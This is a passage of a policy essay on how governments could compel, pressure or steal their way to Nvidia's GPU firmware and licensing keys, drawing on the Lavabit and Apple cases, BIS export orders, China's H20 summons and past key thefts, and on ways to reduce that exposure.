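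Nvidia's remedy relies on the compliance posts it announced in November 2026. CBS News reported that they include the chief compliance officer and a vice president for national security risk, and that the vice president and the chief security officer will report directly to Huang. Giving compliance staff access to the chief executive is usually a good sign, because their warnings reach someone with the power to act, but at Nvidia the chief executive had the undisclosed conflict. Teter believes that Huang withheld information from him.

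The Megaspeed case suggests that Nvidia already had somebody willing to refuse a customer. Teter blocked the sales and, by Huang's account, didn't consult him. But nothing seems to have guaranteed that the server manufacturers would hear of the refusal, or that Huang's public statements would take it into account. The compliance officer could fix the first problem by sending every no-sell decision to all of Nvidia's distributors and to BIS on the same day. The second problem is harder to fix for anyone who works for Huang, and it would help if only the board could dismiss the compliance officer or set that person's pay.

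## Government demands for the keys, and theft of them

Even a compliance officer who answered only to Nvidia's board would have to obey a valid court order. If Nvidia can locate or disable its customers' GPUs, a government can order it to do so, whatever Nvidia intended when it acquired that ability. A company without that ability can truthfully reply that it cannot help. Not creating the keys also removes the risk that someone will steal them.

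How serious a demand is depends on what the government wants. The government could demand records Nvidia already has, order Nvidia to use a power it already has, or make Nvidia build a new one. In the Malaysian case, a US agency might ask for the last internet addresses of the 500 silent GPUs, forbid Nvidia to support the company's machines, or have Nvidia write firmware that stops the chips.

| Demand | What a government could get from Nvidia now | What it could also get if Nvidia issued operating licenses |
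|---|---|---|
| Hand over data | Customer records, Fleet Intelligence reports, perhaps secret keys | Each chip's license history, and the license key |
| Use an existing power | An end to sales, updates or support | An end to renewals, which stops the chips |
| Build a new power | Firmware with a license requirement, for owners who install it | Stricter license terms, with little new engineering |

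Records are the easiest to get. American investigators can usually subpoena business records that a company controls, even if it stores them abroad. The Chip Security Act would leave location data with companies, but an investigator could still ask Nvidia about a particular data center.

### Lavabit's keys

A secret key is also a piece of data, as the small email company Lavabit discovered in 2013. Ladar Levison ran the company from Texas, offering encrypted email to about 400,000 users. That June, a court ordered Lavabit to help the FBI record whom one user, Edward Snowden, was writing to. Snowden had just leaked documents from the National Security Agency. According to the FBI, Levison said he could decrypt the information but did not want to defeat his own system.

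In July, the government got a warrant for the private keys that protected every user's connection to Lavabit. Levison then offered to write a program that would collect only the target's data, for $2,000. Prosecutors refused, partly because they would have had to trust him to run it and would not have received the data in real time. Levison gave them the keys as 11 pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, which he did after two days. He then closed the company.

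An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014 but did not decide whether the government could lawfully demand such keys, because Levison had not properly raised his objections in the lower court. The case shows that a court may order a company to surrender a key that protects all its customers, but not whether the company could win with better legal arguments.

Nvidia has much better lawyers than Lavabit had, but it could face the same escalation, and it could not realistically shut down in protest as Lavabit did. If one license key covered every GPU in the world, an investigation of one customer could put all the others at risk. Nvidia could reduce the danger by using a different key for each country and by preparing in advance a way to answer narrow requests.

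### Apple's signature

The FBI's dispute with Apple involved all three kinds of demand. In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one attacker had used for work, but could not get past its passcode. Apple handed over the backups stored on its servers. In February 2016, a magistrate judge also ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI try as many passcodes as it liked. The FBI could not write this itself, because iPhones accept only system software that Apple has signed, much as Nvidia's GPUs accept only Nvidia's firmware.

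The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other decisions. The Supreme Court had used it in 1977 to make a telephone company assist with surveillance, partly because the burden was small. Apple replied that Congress had never authorized such an order, and that a court could not force engineers to write code they considered dangerous. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. In March, the FBI bought another way into the phone and dropped the case.

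A drug case in Brooklyn tested whether a court could make a company use an ability it already had. The iPhone in that case ran older software from which Apple could extract data, and Apple had done so for investigators at least 70 times. A magistrate judge nevertheless ruled that the All Writs Act did not let him make Apple do it again. The government appealed, then withdrew when someone supplied the passcode. No higher court ruled in either case, so it remains unclear how far the Act can compel a company to use such an ability or build one.

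In a footnote in the San Bernardino case, prosecutors cited the Lavabit decision and wrote that if Apple preferred not to do the programming, it could give the FBI its source code and signing key instead. A similar demand to Nvidia would be for its firmware signing key, which would let the government sign modified firmware that would run on any GPU whose owner installed it.

This kind of order would be less useful against smugglers than it was against Apple. The FBI had the iPhone, but the 500 GPUs may be in Shenzhen, where their owner would not install hostile firmware. The 7,500 GPUs still in Malaysia would be much easier to reach, because honest operators install updates.

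Some countries give companies less room to contest such demands. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the government can secretly require a company to maintain the ability to remove its encryption. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had made such a demand of Apple for its encrypted backups. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers that month. Nvidia could likewise respond to a foreign demand by withdrawing a product or leaving a market.

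### What export orders can reach

BIS can stop Nvidia's exports without going to court. On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license, effective immediately, for any future export of its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, according to a company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter if it sees an unacceptable risk of military use or diversion, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022).

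On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it also needed a license to export the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China. On April 14, it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected charges of $5.5 billion as a result, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

These orders showed that the government can close a market to Nvidia within a day. But they covered only future exports, so the chips already in China kept working. BIS has not publicly tried to make Nvidia disable hardware it has already sold, so nobody knows whether the courts would allow it.

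BIS might never need to find out, because it could forbid Nvidia to renew the chips' operating licenses. Export law already prohibits companies from knowingly servicing illegally exported goods. In March 2022, BIS published a list of about 100 aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent violation of its rules, and warned that anyone who refueled or repaired them without permission could face penalties. If renewing a license counts as servicing a chip, which seems likely, Nvidia could not legally renew the licenses of 500 GPUs it knew had been diverted.

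Licensing is meant to do that to smuggled chips, but BIS could use it to do the same to chips that were not smuggled. It could treat license files as software that needs permission to leave the United States, then refuse permission for an entire country. A letter like the one in 2022 would leave all 8,000 Malaysian GPUs running today, but if they depended on seven-day licenses, it would stop them all in about a week. This is the best version of the argument that holding a power creates exposure, because an agency's ordinary authority to forbid exports would become an authority to shut down foreign data centers.

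### Pressure without an order

A government can also get what it wants from Nvidia by bargaining. In July 2025, President Trump said he had once thought of breaking up the company, before aides told him how hard it would be to create competition for it (Mukherjee, 2025, *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*). Earlier that month, Huang had pressed him in the Oval Office to allow H20 sales again. Within days, Nvidia announced that the administration was changing course (The Telegraph India, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*). Officials linked the decision to trade talks over rare-earth magnets, so Huang's lobbying may not have been the only reason.

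In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses, Newsday (2026) reported. The deal's legal basis was weak because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a license application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia warned investors that any such request could lead to litigation and help competitors that did not have to pay. But it did not go to court, presumably because it cared more about getting the licenses than about avoiding the payment.

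The government gave the later arrangement for the H200 a firmer legal form. It charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they entered the United States on their way to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the other conditions, including checks on buyers and a limit of half the quantity shipped to American customers. BIS could presumably add an operating license to such a list without ordering Nvidia to build anything. Nvidia could refuse and lose the sales. It might manage that in China, where licensed Hopper chips brought in $2.4 billion, or about 2 percent of its revenue, in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Refusing would be much harder if the condition applied to every country that needs an export license.

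Huang's return as chief executive suggests that the White House can influence Nvidia even when it has no license to offer the company. The board accepted his resignation on November 11, 2026, during the scandal over his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. On November 17, its chairman said the directors did not intend to take him back. On November 22, they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

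Two days before the vote, Trump publicly urged Nvidia to rehire Huang, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Semafor reported that he also called into a board meeting to argue for it, a claim that *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) attributes to one unnamed person. Trump would not say whether he had called in, but he told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports Huang's testimony that Vice President JD Vance had offered to let the directors speak to officials who could reassure them. Nvidia confirmed that "senior levels of the United States government" had given input that persuaded the board Huang was no national security risk, but it did not name the officials.

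None of this proves that Trump threatened the board. The directors had a strong commercial reason to change their minds, since many employees and investors wanted Huang back and the shares rose 31 percent on the day of the announcement. The Korea Times reported that Huang told senators he did not think Trump expected anything in return. Still, the board reversed its decision within five days and relied on assurances from a government whose Justice Department was investigating one of Nvidia's customers.

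A chief executive who owes his job partly to the president would find it harder to refuse a request about that customer, or any other. The request might well be for leniency. The White House could, for example, want Nvidia to keep renewing licenses for a suspect data center in a country that was about to sign a trade deal. The president may also have a personal interest. Truthout's *Huang Claims He Wasn’t Aware Trump Had Tens of Millions Invested* cites a Washington Post estimate that Trump held between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia stock at the end of August 2026. The White House says he does not manage his investments, and Huang said he did not know about the holding.

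Informal requests are also hard to investigate, whereas a court order leaves a document that somebody can appeal. Truthout quotes Representative Meeks as saying that Huang admitted he regularly deletes his text messages.

### China's summons over the H20

Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia because they fear the same powers already exist. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over the H20. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said that Nvidia's chips had been found to have serious security problems, and that American AI experts had revealed that the chips' tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking on exported chips. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025)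 took this as a reference to the Chip Security Act.

The CAC invoked Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor" risks and submit supporting material, China Daily (2025) reported. Its statement did not name the experts it cited or give technical evidence. The CAC may have been referring to Representative Foster, a former physicist who had told Reuters that May that much of the technology for tracking was already built into Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to Fortune (2025), and it repeated the denial in its "no kill switches" statement a few days later.

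Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Nvidia had sold about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the American license requirement took full effect. Nvidia sold about $50 million of them in the quarter that ended in October, when the US government was willing to license them again.

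Fear of remote shutdown can explain only part of that drop. The Chinese government also wants companies to buy domestic chips, and a security warning is a convenient way to persuade them. It later restricted the more powerful H200. Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in late 2026 for permission to enter mainland China, though several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The advice about government work is the best evidence of a real security concern, because hidden controls would matter most in that work.

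Proving that a chip has no backdoor is difficult, so Nvidia could not easily have satisfied the CAC even if its denial was true. An operating license would make its position worse, because Nvidia would have to admit that someone in the United States could stop its chips and explain why that person would never do so for political reasons.

### Orders that conflict

To convince the CAC, Nvidia might have had to show it detailed designs or source code. American export controls also cover the technology for making advanced chips, so Nvidia probably could not have handed over much of this without a US license. Nvidia would likewise need the Chinese government's permission to give American investigators records stored in China, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give such data to foreign courts or police without it.

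Operating licenses would create a sharper conflict, because the US and China could give Nvidia contradictory orders. Suppose BIS told Nvidia to stop renewing licenses for a Chinese company's GPUs. The company could sue Nvidia under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 for helping to enforce foreign sanctions, and a Chinese court might order Nvidia to resume renewing them.

The French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, an American manufacturer, was in this position in 1982. The US government forbade it to ship compressors for a Soviet gas pipeline, and the French government ordered it to deliver them. It delivered, and the US Commerce Department cut it off from American goods and technology. President Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions that November, less than three months later. The company could do little except choose which government to disobey, and the dispute ended because the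 governments settled it.

Nvidia would almost certainly choose the United States, where its headquarters and executives are. China's main leverage is access to its market, and that leverage is weaker now that Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips there. China also has other ways to retaliate. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

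Conflicts with friendlier countries may be more common. If a hospital rented some of the 7,500 GPUs still in Malaysia, a Malaysian judge could order Nvidia to keep them running while BIS investigated. Nvidia would need to know in advance which order to follow. Governments could settle this before any chips need licenses, for example by letting the host country require a short license extension for essential services.

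### Stolen keys and broken checks

Hackers have already stolen signing keys from Nvidia. In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into the company's network and began publishing stolen files. The group demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove the limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. A London jury later found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks.

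The files included two certificates, with their private keys, that Nvidia had once used to sign Windows drivers. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them because it made exceptions for older software. Within days, criminals were using the certificates to make malware look like Nvidia's software.

These keys could not sign GPU firmware, and there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the key that does. Companies usually keep their most important keys in special hardware that produces signatures without revealing the key. But the breach shows that an old key stays dangerous as long as any device accepts it. Microsoft could block the stolen certificates by updating Windows, but someone running 500 smuggled GPUs on forged licenses would have no reason to install an update that made those licenses useless.

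Honest owners would bear most of the burden of replacing a stolen license key. They would have to install firmware containing the new public key on each chip before its current license ran out. With seven-day licenses, the Malaysian company would have at most a week to update its 7,500 remaining GPUs. The issuer could avoid this rush by storing a spare public key on every chip before sale and keeping the matching private key apart from the one in use.

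Governments also steal signing keys. In 2023, hackers whom American officials linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials and read officials' email. Their victims included Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS. A US review board reported a year later that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. A key that could keep any smuggled GPU running would be an obvious target for similar groups.

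An attacker may not need a key if the chip checks signatures badly. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed a flaw in how several generations of AMD processors checked updates to microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. The check used a mathematical function unsuited to the purpose, so the researchers could write updates that the processors accepted as AMD's own, even though AMD's private key had never left the company. In a demonstration, they made a processor's random-number generator return the number four every time. AMD fixed the flaw with updates that computer manufacturers and owners then had to install.

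An attacker needed administrator-level control of the computer to exploit the flaw. That requirement protects most of AMD's customers, but it wouldn't help enforce export controls, because smugglers would have that control over their own computers. If a GPU's license check had a comparable flaw, owners could approve their own licenses, however carefully the issuer guarded its key. If the flaw were in code fixed at manufacture, Nvidia might have to replace the chips. Outside experts should therefore review the license check before any chip depends on it.

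### Ways to reduce the exposure

The simplest protection is for Nvidia not to have the power to stop its chips. Apple's experience gives this some support. In 2014, Apple changed its software so that it could no longer extract data from newer locked iPhones, which turned a routine request into a legal fight that the FBI never won. Nvidia is more exposed than a company with no control over its chips, because it could sign firmware that stops them. But Nvidia would need time to write that firmware and customers would have to install it, which would give both a chance to object in court.

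If Nvidia lacks the power to meet a government demand, that protects it mainly against judges and officials who rely on older laws. A new law could require it to build that power. Congress required telephone companies to build wiretapping capabilities into their networks in 1994, and Foster's planned bill would do something similar for AI chips.

If chips need licenses, the issuer's key could be split using the threshold signing described earlier, with three of five members required to sign. An order to Nvidia alone could then neither stop a chip nor license one. But if the White House could sway both BIS and Nvidia, it would need only one more member to agree. Splitting the issuer's key would also leave Nvidia's firmware signing key as exposed as before.

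Revoking a key helps only if somebody knows that another party has it. Levison surrendered Lavabit's keys in August 2013, but a court had forbidden him to tell anyone. The company that had issued Lavabit's certificate revoked it in October, after the court unsealed the case. A similar order could prevent Nvidia from warning data centers that a government had copied one of its keys. Keeping the key in hardware that never releases it would help, because Nvidia would have no copy to surrender. A court could still order Nvidia to sign something with it.

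Giving the license key to BIS would take Nvidia out of some of these disputes. China could not summon BIS, and an American court would have less reason to demand the key from Nvidia, which wouldn't have it. Foreign buyers might not be reassured, because the government they were worried about would hold the key. BIS would also need better security than it has sometimes had. In 2006, hackers working through Chinese servers broke into its computers so thoroughly that it replaced hundreds of them and cut off its employees' normal internet access for over a month.

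The political pressure would also move to BIS, where it would probably meet less resistance. Apple contested the FBI's order in public for six weeks, but a BIS official who refused a White House instruction could lose their job. Congress could help by requiring a written order, with reasons, for any decision to stop a chip that had passed its checks or to renew one that had failed. An official who received a phone call about a particular data center would then have a legal reason to ask for the instruction in writing. Congress could also let a chip's owner challenge a shutdown in court.
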